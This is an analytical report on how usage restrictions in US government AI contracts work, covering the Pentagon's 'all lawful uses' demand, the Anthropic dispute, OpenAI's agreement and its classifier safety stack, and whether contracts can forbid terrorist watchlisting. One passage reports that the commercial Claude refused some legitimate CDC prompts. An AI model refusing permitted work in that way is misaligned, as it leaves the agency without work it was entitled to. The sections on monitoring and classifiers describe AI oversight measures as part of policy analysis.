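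Meta would have one legal advantage over Anthropic. An agency that downloads Llama makes a copy of it, so Meta could try to sue for copyright infringement, as Bitmanagement did when the Navy copied its software. Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights. Even if it does, a copyright owner can win money from the federal government but can't get a court order to stop the use. Because Meta gives Llama away, a court might decide that Meta had lost very little.

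If an integrator downloads the model, the agency may never see the licence. For example, Microsoft's terms for Llama on Azure require a company that uses the model in a product to display "Built with Llama" on a website or in its documentation. An official could learn from this notice which model the product contains, but not which uses Meta forbids.

An open-weight model is easier to control when a cloud company runs it. AWS itself sells Llama, Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Bedrock, and links to each developer's licence. A customer that breaks the licence could lose the service, but Amazon would have to withdraw it. On Azure, Meta can enforce its restrictions directly, but Microsoft controls the service.

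Microsoft's Llama terms also leave out the exception Meta announced in 2024, which allows US national security agencies to use Llama. The terms forbid uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". A Navy office that ran Llama on Azure would have Meta's public permission for something its contract appeared to prohibit. Meta would be unlikely to complain, but the office would be wise to get the exception in writing from Microsoft.

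The Pentagon has taken an interest in open models partly because of its experience with Anthropic. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", including Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that develops open models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that relying on one partner was irresponsible, and that one partner hadn't wanted to work with the department the way the department wanted. According to DefenseScoop, Michael described using open-source models as a new effort that would give the Pentagon more than one path.

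Open models give the government an alternative when a developer insists on a restriction. They don't have to be as good as Claude or GPT to be useful. Pulling names, dates and routes out of travel records is fairly simple work for a language model, so a downloaded model would probably be good enough for an agency that wanted help with a watchlist.

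## Defence agreements and the demand for all lawful uses

A developer that signs directly with the Pentagon can write its usage policy into the agreement and refuse to sign without it, rather than rely on a reseller or integrator to pass it on. Its restrictions should therefore be strongest in these agreements. But the Pentagon is an unusually powerful customer, and in late 2025 it began asking developers to let it use their models for anything the law allows.

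### What an other transaction agreement leaves open

An other transaction agreement has few of the standard clauses of an ordinary federal contract. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to it, as Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, so each side has only the termination rights and dispute procedures it negotiated.

In a defence agreement, a developer could ask for a right to suspend service as soon as it learned of a forbidden use, rather than promise to keep serving the agency throughout a dispute, as Anthropic does in Carahsoft's schedule contract. The Pentagon could equally ask for a right to keep the model running for a year after a disagreement. If neither side raises the subject, there may be no rule on whether service continues during a dispute.

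The Pentagon announced the first of these agreements for AI models, with OpenAI, in June 2025, a month before those with Anthropic, Google and xAI. The agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million at the time, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, and the total committed was about the same in March 2026. A developer that walked away from such an agreement would therefore mostly lose the prospect of future work.

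### The prototype agreements of 2025

The Intercept sued for the four agreements under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the companies agreed to a very broad purpose, which was to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" in areas from logistics to "warfighting". The article quotes no list of forbidden uses from the 2025 agreements, though the redacted passages could contain one.

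All four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon could give the companies test data, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on "responsible AI".

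A developer in this position learns much more about its customer than one that sells through Carahsoft. But the briefings were meant to help the companies develop and release suitable technology. A developer can know that an intelligence unit wants help with travel records without knowing whether someone used its model to put a particular traveller on a watchlist.

The companies also agreed to take part in simulated scenarios and in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. The exercises do let a developer warn that its model is bad at, for example, telling apart two people with the same name, but nothing in the published passages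 obliges the Pentagon to act on the warning.

Later amendments added products and services, but the government redacted what they were, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, has a fully redacted section called "System Oversight". The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, which could include one.

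Anthropic's restrictions seem to have reached the Pentagon less directly. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners agreed to a special usage policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 that policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In 2024 Anthropic had publicly described an exception only for foreign intelligence analysis, so it had since relaxed its rules considerably for the Pentagon.

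Under its direct agreement of July 2025, Anthropic would identify possible uses and eventually design a prototype, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The complaint also states that the Pentagon "had previously agreed to those same conditions" on surveillance and weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon signed the special policy itself or only its contractors did. Even for Anthropic, the developer with the firmest restrictions, much of the actual military use went through an intermediary.

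### A document that may have been a draft

One of the released documents, an updated version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, suggests that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse requests, as well as permission to use them. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A contract can allow a use that the model still refuses to help with, and this wording would have addressed that problem in the model itself. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, shows OpenAI agreeing to a version with the same number.

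The government's account of the document changed several times, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised to send the right one, without giving a date.

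OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase, that the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and that it has never accepted such language. The Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if an earlier version had contained it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since companies and agencies often exchange drafts under the same number. The signed text would show whether it is correct, but neither side gave it to The Intercept. The document is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, because OpenAI attributes the phrase to the Pentagon. The agreement of 27 February has the same heading on testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted everything under it.

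### The Pentagon's demand

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Because the term covered contractors, an integrator such as Palantir could have relied on it for defence work, and Anthropic would have found it hard to hold Palantir to a stricter policy.

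The Pentagon later extended the demand to every current and future use of Claude, according to Anthropic. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand a general rule. In a memorandum, he gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also ordered them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman points out that this instruction can reasonably cover a model's filters and refusals as well as the words of a contract.

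Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, one against lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and one against mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it had never trained or tested Claude for them and didn't think Claude could do the work reliably. Better models might eventually remove that objection. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI had made possible things that "existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies can buy Americans' phone-location records from commercial data brokers. A person would need months to turn millions of those records into individual histories, but a model could do it quickly. A promise to use Claude lawfully doesn't address this concern, which is about uses the law permits.

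At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had ever raised them or would ever hold a "veto power" over the department. The Pentagon could also point to a case from 2025, when safeguards in the ordinary commercial version of Claude obstructed legitimate work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by refusing some of the agency's prompts.

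Such refusals are a real drawback of restrictions, and a military user might face them at a worse moment. But Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The refusals also came from a general model not adapted for public health, and they were unrelated to either of Anthropic's two exceptions.

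### The wording each side offered

From December to March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Little of that language is public, but thezvi quotes one sentence of it from Michael, in which the Pentagon offered to affirm that it would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate".

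Anthropic's lawyers saw the last two words as a loophole. A commander who worried that an enemy could hijack a drone's override might conclude that an override was not appropriate, and the clause would then not require one.

Both sides offered concessions late in the talks, according to thezvi. Anthropic offered to let the Pentagon use Claude on material collected under the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Pentagon offered to drop most uses of the phrase "as appropriate". But it still wanted Claude to analyse large amounts of commercial and public data about Americans, and Anthropic would not agree.

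If this account is right, the two sides disagreed about much less than their public statements suggested. The court record gives the account some support, since the Pentagon kept negotiating after the break and told Anthropic that "we are very close here". But Anthropic's exact proposals on surveillance are unpublished, and an exception for "mass surveillance" could be broad or narrow depending on how it defined the term.

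The Pentagon's deadline passed on 27 February without a deal, and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A California court later ruled the label unlawful, but an appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge under another statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What OpenAI signed on 27 February

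OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day, after a few days of negotiation. It published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to several limits.

The limit on weapons bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth, so the limit depends heavily on the department's own policy. The main policy, a 2023 directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

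The limit on surveillance is also weak. The agreement rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so a programme with a time limit and a supervisor might comply. The Pentagon could also argue that information is no longer private once a data broker sells it. The restriction ends with "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the Constitution, two statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives.

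The agreement forbids using the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Act restricts the military's role in civilian policing. The clause prohibits uses that are already illegal and makes them a breach of contract too.

Critics said that all this left room for legal surveillance that most people would object to. Some OpenAI staff accepted the point. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar.

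### The March amendment, phrase by phrase

On 2 March OpenAI announced two additional sentences. Under the first, the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

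Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon "may swallow the prohibition" on domestic surveillance unless such surveillance is defined to cover foreseeable results. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts, and 40 of the 300 people on the map turned out to be Americans, the Pentagon could say it had intended to investigate only the dealer. The clause's second sentence doesn't help, because "deliberate" means much the same as "intentional". OpenAI would also have to prove what officials intended, which is harder than proving what they did.

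The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the surveillance ban supports existing law, or that it goes no further than existing law. On the second reading, surveillance that the law allows does not breach the ban. Tillipman leans towards that reading because the rest of the published agreement also defines its limits by legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets.

There is a good argument that the ban goes further than existing law. The law generally lets agencies analyse data they have bought, but the second sentence expressly prohibits using bought data for deliberate tracking. That prohibition would have almost no effect if the ban only restated the law.

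Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, welcomed the restriction on commercially acquired data as new and needed, in comments that thezvi reprints. He then imagined how an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer would get around it. The lawyer would argue that "surveillance" carries its technical meaning from FISA, which covers intercepting communications, not analysing purchased records. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" require persistence, so a single search is neither.

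The argument about FISA probably fails, since the sentence itself treats the use of purchased data as a possible form of surveillance. The argument about single searches is more troubling. An official could ask who visited a particular mosque last Friday and never follow any of the visitors afterwards. It would hardly matter to those people that the official searched only once.

Carson also noticed that the sentence begins with what the Pentagon "understands", rather than stating that the limitation prohibits these things. The Pentagon might later claim that its understanding had changed. That claim would be hard to defend because the Pentagon had signed the understanding, but the plainer wording would have avoided the argument.

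The table compares four tasks, assuming that each is lawful.

| Task | February text | After the March amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Following a named American for a month with purchased location data | Probably allowed | Forbidden, unless the ban goes no further than the law |
| Listing everyone who visited one mosque last Friday, from purchased data | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Mapping a foreign arms dealer's contacts, some of whom prove to be American | Allowed | Probably allowed |
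| Following a foreign tourist around Chicago | Allowed | Probably still allowed |

The last row depends on who counts as a US person. FISA's definition covers citizens and permanent residents but not tourists or people on temporary work visas. If the amendment uses the same definition, the new limit protects few of the foreign travellers most likely to be on a border watchlist.

### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

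OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. This could be the most useful protection, because an agency without access can't use the services for surveillance, whatever anyone intends and however anyone defines surveillance.

But OpenAI published no contract language for the exclusion, and its descriptions differ. According to its website, serving these agencies would need "a new agreement". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that doing so would need "a follow-on modification to our contract", Townhall reported. The parties can usually sign a modification faster than a new agreement, and outsiders are less likely to hear about it. The Pentagon had already modified OpenAI's 2025 agreement several times.

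The exclusion also applies only to intelligence agencies, so it doesn't cover intelligence work done elsewhere. A regional military command has its own intelligence staff, who may not belong to an intelligence agency. OpenAI's February agreement has a paragraph on "intelligence activities", so the parties evidently expected someone at the Pentagon to use the models for such work.

### Why a limit tied to the law favours the government

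Suppose Pentagon analysts want to use OpenAI's model to build files on 500 Americans who attended a protest, using purchased data. The Pentagon's lawyers conclude that this is lawful and is not "surveillance", but OpenAI's lawyers disagree. The analysts can build the files anyway because, as Tillipman explains, the government acts on its own reading during a dispute, and the developer's remedy may come months or years later.

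An explicit ban would also need interpreting. If the contract banned using the model to analyse purchased data about Americans, the two sides could still argue about what counts as purchased. But they would be arguing about their own agreement, and the Pentagon's opinion of the Fourth Amendment would not matter. Under OpenAI's wording, that opinion may decide whether the use is allowed. The Pentagon also has access to classified legal opinions that OpenAI might never see.

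OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. That would be valuable, particularly for executive orders and Pentagon directives, which the government can change without Congress. But the phrase comes from OpenAI's explanation and does not appear in the published contract language. The published text gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons, which helps OpenAI's case there. It gives no date for the executive order on intelligence, and it refers only to "applicable" directives on surveillance. Most of the legal opinion that thezvi surveyed rejected OpenAI's reading.

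Even a successful freeze would preserve only the text of a law, and its interpretation could still change. In the 2000s, without a new statute, the government persuaded a secret court that the phone records of nearly everyone in the country were "relevant" to terrorism investigations, a surprising interpretation of an ordinary word.

### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI relies on technical controls and its own staff as well as the contract. It says that its models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that it controls. The stack includes classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI can update them, and it says they let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It also promises not to supply models without safety training and not to install any of its models on devices such as drones. OpenAI engineers with security clearances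 help the Pentagon use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

The best part of OpenAI's argument is that a classifier can block a request to profile protesters immediately, whatever the Pentagon's lawyers think, whereas a lawsuit would come too late. Such a classifier would also give OpenAI more control than Anthropic had. The district court found that Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit" which it could not enforce technologically. thezvi had reported that Claude Gov had classifiers able to block requests, but the court found that Claude Gov's monitoring system could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

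The Pentagon has a contractual right to all lawful uses, so if the safety stack blocks a lawful request, it could complain that OpenAI isn't delivering what it promised. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the stack but hasn't published the clause that gives it this discretion, and Tillipman regards the conflict as unresolved. Hegseth's memorandum suggests how the Pentagon would want to resolve it.

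Altman sounded less confident when speaking to staff than OpenAI did on its website. He told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. On this view, OpenAI can keep its safeguards only while its models are good enough for the government to tolerate them.

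The cleared engineers could notice a misuse that a distant developer would miss. But the February agreement describes their job as helping government staff install and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. An engineer who helps a commander use the system every day may be reluctant to report that commander for misusing it.

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman doubts this would be enough, because termination comes after the misuse and the government may not allow it. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

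### The eight agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies for classified networks on 1 May 2026. According to Warren, they were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The Pentagon's stated standard was "lawful operational use". The word "operational" might exclude something that "all lawful uses" would allow, or it might have no legal effect. Nobody outside the deals can tell, because the Pentagon released no contract text.

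In a July letter, Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms. She asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same language, whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. The last question matters for judging the February negotiations. If Google, for example, obtained a firm ban on analysing bulk data about Americans, then the Pentagon was willing to accept such a ban, and Anthropic failed to get one for some other reason. If all eight accepted the standard without exceptions, a ninth company would have very little chance of getting an exception.

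The list also raises the resale problem again, because Amazon and Microsoft host other developers' models. If Amazon promised the Pentagon lawful operational use of every model it hosts, it may have promised rights that some of their developers never gave it. Carahsoft might have done the same under GSA's March draft.

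## Whether a contract can forbid watchlisting

A contract that allows any lawful use of a model also allows most watchlisting, because courts have repeatedly declined to rewrite the US government's terrorist watchlist. A usage policy can forbid uses that the law allows. But developers mostly ban tracking, profiling and scoring, and much of the work of keeping a watchlist is more routine, such as checking whether two records describe the same person.

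### How people get onto the terrorist watchlist

The watchlist is a set of names, birth dates, photographs, fingerprints and other details that identify known or suspected terrorists. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs with staff from other agencies, maintains it. In *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV*, a 2021 ruling on whether the list is constitutional, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit put its size at 1.16 million people, of whom only about 4,600 were US citizens. Reason's *Minority report* (2026) put the number of Americans on the list at under 10,000 when President Trump's second term began.

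To nominate someone to the terrorist watchlist, a federal agency must have a "reasonable suspicion" that the person has engaged in terrorism, is doing so or intends to. Preparing for terrorism or helping with it also counts. The agency needs specific information that it can put into words, but less than the probable cause police need for an arrest. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), the nominating agency reviews the case first, then either the National Counterterrorism Center or the FBI, and finally the Threat Screening Center.

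The center received about 113,000 nominations a year at the time of the Elhady ruling and accepted around 99% of them. That could mean agencies filter out weak cases early, or that the final review is light. Only the FBI can nominate people for purely domestic terrorism, and it also runs the center that receives the nominations.

Officials can consider a person's travel, associates, financial transactions and even ethnic or religious affiliations. The FBI says nobody goes on the list solely because of their race, religion or constitutionally protected beliefs, according to Coin Center's *The FBI wants to use predictive AI for its watchlist*. The word "solely" allows officials to count a belief alongside other evidence.

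The list also includes people who don't meet the standard. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* of August 2025, an earlier report with the same title, describes "exceptions" for people connected to or associated with known or suspected terrorists. A US citizen listed this way might lose access to faster airport screening, while a permanent resident might face closer immigration checks. By contrast, people on the No Fly List can't board any flight that enters, leaves or crosses the United States.

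*The Terrorist Watchlist*, Sacco's briefing for Congress, defines a nomination as any proposed change to a record, including adding supplementary information to an existing one, which officials often call enrichment. An analyst who finds a listed man's new phone number and adds it to his record is therefore also watchlisting, even if the man was listed years ago.

### Encounters and redress

Agencies check the list when people apply for a visa, book a flight, cross the border or seek certain jobs. Local police check it too, often automatically, because a routine query during a traffic stop also searches a version of the list. If the name might match, the officer sees an alert with a phone number for the Threat Screening Center, where an analyst works out whether the driver is the listed person.

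The analyst may also ask the officer for more information, such as a description of the car, so each encounter can add to the record that led to it.

This process doesn't work consistently. GAO counted 2,198 state, local and tribal police agencies that reported at least one confirmed match between fiscal years 2019 and 2024. But in 12 of its 26 interviews, officials said their officers didn't always call when they should. In six interviews, they said the alert was hard to spot among everything else on the screen.

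People on the list usually don't know they are on it, because the government generally refuses to confirm or deny it. Travellers who have had trouble at an airport or border can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review their records. From December 2021 to September 2023, US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made about 20,000 of these requests, and GAO found that 289 concerned the watchlist. The government changed nothing in 171 of those cases, removed 88 people from the list, moved nine to a less restrictive category, and found that 21 had never been on it.

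Of the 268 people who complained and were on the list, the government removed about a third. Some of those removed may have belonged there when an agency nominated them, and the sample is small and limited to people who had a reason to complain. Still, an integrator that connects a model to these records should expect some to be wrong or out of date.

### What the courts have decided

The 23 plaintiffs in Elhady argued that the government owed them more procedural safeguards before delaying them at airports and borders. The Fourth Circuit ruled against them, holding that these delays, "although regrettable", didn't violate a constitutionally protected liberty, and that any major redesign of the watchlist was up to the "democratic branches". Two other appeals courts had already reached similar conclusions.

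The ruling doesn't make every nomination legal, because the court said that individual uses of the list could still break the law. Later plaintiffs have done better by suing over their own treatment. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a US citizen said that FBI agents had offered to help get him off the No Fly List if he informed on members of his mosque. The government took him off the list in 2016 and asked the courts to dismiss his case. The Supreme Court unanimously refused because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't list him again for similar conduct, but it didn't decide whether listing him had been lawful.

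In *Saadiq Long v. Pamela Jo Bondi* (2025), the Fourth Circuit applied *Fikre* to an Air Force veteran and truck driver who first sued in 2015. The court also let Long challenge his place on the wider watchlist, because the government had denied him credentials for his work. It too left the question of legality to a later stage.

A contract that allows only lawful uses would therefore forbid unlawful nominations to the watchlist, but a court might take ten years to decide whether a particular nomination was unlawful. A one-year order for a model would have ended long before then. The ordinary operation of the watchlist would comply with the contract anyway.

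The executive branch can also change what the list is for, so a developer that accepts "lawful watchlisting" also accepts any lawful list a later administration keeps. In March 2025 the FBI renamed the Terrorist Screening Center the Threat Screening Center and said it was expanding the watchlist to cover members of newly designated cartels and gangs, according to Punjab Outlook's *The Terrorist Screening Center Changes Name to the Threat Screening Center*, which reprints the FBI's announcement. Klippenstein reports in *Secretive Watchlisting Center Executing NSPM-7* that the FBI made the same name change in January 2021 and reversed it days later under President Biden.

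### Other government lists

Other lists are easy to confuse with the terrorist watchlist but have their own purposes and standards. The Threat Screening Center also keeps a separate list for transnational organised crime, which it began developing in 2015. A contract that forbade only "terrorist watchlisting" would not cover that list.

In September 2025 Trump issued a memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence, known as NSPM-7. It describes "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" as common threads in violent conduct. The Intercept's *Are You on Trump’s List of Domestic Terrorists?* (2025) reported that the administration was using the memorandum to compile a list of alleged domestic terror groups and wouldn't disclose which groups were on it. The list could lead officials to investigate the groups' members or nominate them for the watchlist, but its existence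 doesn't show that the FBI has put people on the watchlist for protesting.

*Terrorizing Migrants*, a Brown University paper, criticises the government for applying counterterrorism precedents to migrants, but notes that many deportations rested on immigration laws unrelated to terrorism. If an immigration office used a model to compile names for deportation, or to collect critical posts by visa holders, that work might not involve the terrorist watchlist at all, and the reasonable-suspicion standard wouldn't necessarily apply to the office's own list.

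### The FBI's search for AI

On 27 March 2026 the FBI asked companies what AI they could offer the Threat Screening Center. According to its notice, *Threat Screening Center AI Enhancement* (2026), the FBI wants to automate "time-intensive, repeatable manual tasks" involving large volumes of data. The notice also mentions querying outside systems for "data enrichment / enhancement". Replies were due two weeks later. The notice was a request for information, so no contract would follow from it directly.

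According to Govly's *FBI Threat Screening Center AI-Enabled Solutions RFI* (2026), the attachments list six capabilities. Most sound like office software. The FBI wants a searchable collection of its own procedures, a way to search several databases at once, automatic reports about a given identifier, answers to questions in ordinary language, and charts and maps. It also wants the software to cite its sources throughout.

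The remaining item is "predictive modeling". The software would compare new data with existing records, looking for similar patterns and attributes, "to predict where additional relevant information may be derived across federated systems". Read literally, this passage is about predicting where to find more information. Reason, however, concluded that the center wants AI to help predict who might be a terrorist. Coin Center's writer admitted to not knowing exactly what the passage meant.

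The two readings may differ little in practice. If software finds that a stranger shares an address, a travel route and a bank with a man on a watchlist, and prompts an analyst to look for more information on the stranger, the analyst has a new suspect even though nobody asked the software to identify dangerous people.

The FBI's request also cites "National Security Presidential Memorandum 7", which has alarmed people who know the 2025 memorandum. Reason and Coin Center both think the FBI probably meant Trump's 2017 memorandum with the same number, which covers sharing information about security threats between agencies. Coin Center still worries that "attribute correlation" could treat lawful political beliefs as signs of danger, since existing records may already contain those beliefs.

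No public evidence shows that the center uses Claude, ChatGPT or any other named developer's language model for watchlisting. The FBI's request named no vendor, and the FBI declined to comment to Reason. In CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says* (2026), Deputy Director Christopher Raia describes AI as a tool for identifying threats and acting on them faster, but that doesn't establish that any particular model is used for the list.

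The center already uses commercial software to match names. In the FBI's *TSC Data Search Software Requirement* (2024), the center sought to renew a product that handles nicknames, aliases and spelling variations across up to 50 terabytes of data. Vendors needed a FedRAMP High rating, which Claude for Government also has.

The FBI asked companies for details of their GSA schedules and authorised resellers, so it may well buy through a contract like Carahsoft's. A ban on tracking people would probably still apply to an order for "data enrichment", but not to one for "predictive modelling to identify people for threat screening".

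### A nomination in six requests

Suppose an FBI analyst uses a model for each step of preparing a watchlist nomination. The analyst asks it to translate an email from a man abroad, summarise his file, and check whether he is already on the list under another spelling of his name. The analyst then asks it to find everyone who has shared a flight or address with him, rank those people by how closely they resemble listed suspects, and draft a nomination for the person ranked highest.

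Only the last request has to mention a nomination. The first could have come from any translation agency.

The table applies the November 2026 policies and assumes that no government exception changes them. The last column also assumes that OpenAI has approved the work, because without approval the analyst couldn't use its models even for the translation.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI, after approval |
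|---|---|---|
| Translate an email | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Summarise a file | Unclear if the file traces movements or contacts | Probably allowed |
| Match two names | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| List a person's connections | Forbidden without consent | Doubtful if it profiles people from private information |
| Rank people by resemblance to suspects | Forbidden if it suggests whom to investigate | Forbidden if it classifies them by behaviour or personal traits |
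| Draft a nomination | Unclear | Probably allowed with human review |

A contract term allowing any lawful use would permit all six requests, provided the nomination was lawful. The FBI might not have such a term, because the Pentagon demanded one for its own contracts and GSA seems to have dropped the version in its March draft.

The draft nomination is a hard case under Anthropic's policy. The policy forbids customers to use Claude to suggest whom to investigate, charge or arrest, but putting someone on a watchlist is none of these. The FBI could say that it had finished investigating, or that a nomination only affects how officers screen the person later. If the analyst had already decided to nominate the man, the model would only be writing up that decision.

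Anthropic would have a better argument under its ban on tracking people through their movements, communications and associations. A nomination built from those records is the product of tracking, whoever makes the final decision. But the argument depends on considering all six requests together, because the translation is harmless by itself. A developer that banned translation would lose most of its customers.

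OpenAI's approval rule avoids this problem because it applies based on the purpose of the use. It covers an analyst's request for a translation as well as a request for a ranking, because both serve national security. Its weakness is that it only requires permission, so once OpenAI has approved "threat screening", most of the protection has to come from the conditions it attached.

### How bought data makes longer files lawful

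The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of someone's movements. Data brokers sell similar records, which they may have collected from a weather app or a game. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling doesn't apply when an agency buys these records, because nobody has forced the broker to sell. An agency can often buy records that it would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

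This matters for a watchlist because an analyst needs enough information about a person to meet the standard for nominating them. A name and a vague tip may not be enough, but a year of the person's locations, purchases and posts gives the analyst hundreds of facts to choose from, and some will probably look suspicious.

The FBI can also open an assessment, its lowest level of inquiry, without particular facts suggesting that someone has done anything wrong, as long as it has an authorised purpose such as preventing federal crimes or protecting national security. *AI Makes Surveillance Simple* (2026), a paper by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, argues that the 2025 memorandum supplies such a purpose. According to the paper, the memorandum creates no new legal powers but pushes agencies to combine existing ones with their own files, commercial data and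 AI. This is an advocate's reading, but it doesn't depend on anyone breaking the law.

This could grow quickly. Suppose an agency buys a month of location data on a million phones, 100 of which belong to people on the watchlist. It marks every phone that came within 20 metres of a listed person's phone on three different days. Most of these encounters are coincidences involving neighbours, commuters and people who use the same gym. If coincidence alone marks one phone in 500, about 2,000 people will appear connected to a suspected terrorist.

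Standing near a suspect on a train surely isn't enough for reasonable suspicion. But it gives the agency 2,000 people to look at more closely, and in an afternoon a model could summarise everything else the agency had bought about each of them. The exceptions make this more worrying, because they cover people who don't meet the standard themselves but are associated with suspects. How much contact counts as an association is not public.

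The FBI's internal policies set some of the limits on this work. *Use of Open Source Information by the FBI*, a staff report from the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), describes the bureau's policies on openly available information. The FBI agreed to make significant portions of those policies public. A contract that requires only lawful use might not enforce them.

### What an effective ban would have to name

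A developer that really wanted to keep its model out of watchlisting would need something like this in the agency's order:

> The agency will not use the model, or anything the model produces, to choose people for a government list of suspected threats, to propose or justify listing them, to add to their records, or to screen others against the list. This applies to people of every nationality and to data from every source, including purchased or publicly available data. It applies even when the law permits the use. The agency will not share the model's output for these purposes, and will pass on this restriction with any output it shares. The agency may use the model to correct errors that harm a person on the list.

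The ban describes the purpose of the list and doesn't use the word "terrorist", so an agency couldn't avoid it by calling the list a risk register. The ban also covers enrichment and screening, because a ban on nominations alone would leave the FBI free to use the model on the million or so people already listed.

A ban on watchlisting protects far more people if it covers every nationality. In the figures from Elhady, US citizens were about 0.4% of the people on the watchlist. Limits that protect only US persons, like the ones in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, would leave out nearly everyone on it.

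The sentence on data sources stops an agency from arguing that it is only reading data that anyone could buy. Without the sentence on lawful uses, an agency could argue that the parties meant to ban only watchlists that are already illegal.

The promise about outputs is probably the easiest to forget. Suppose a border agency uses Claude to summarise a traveller's messages during an ordinary customs inquiry, then emails the summary to the FBI, where an analyst pastes it into a watchlist nomination. The FBI hasn't used Claude, and the border agency didn't use it for watchlisting, so no one has broken the contract unless it covers later uses of the summary.

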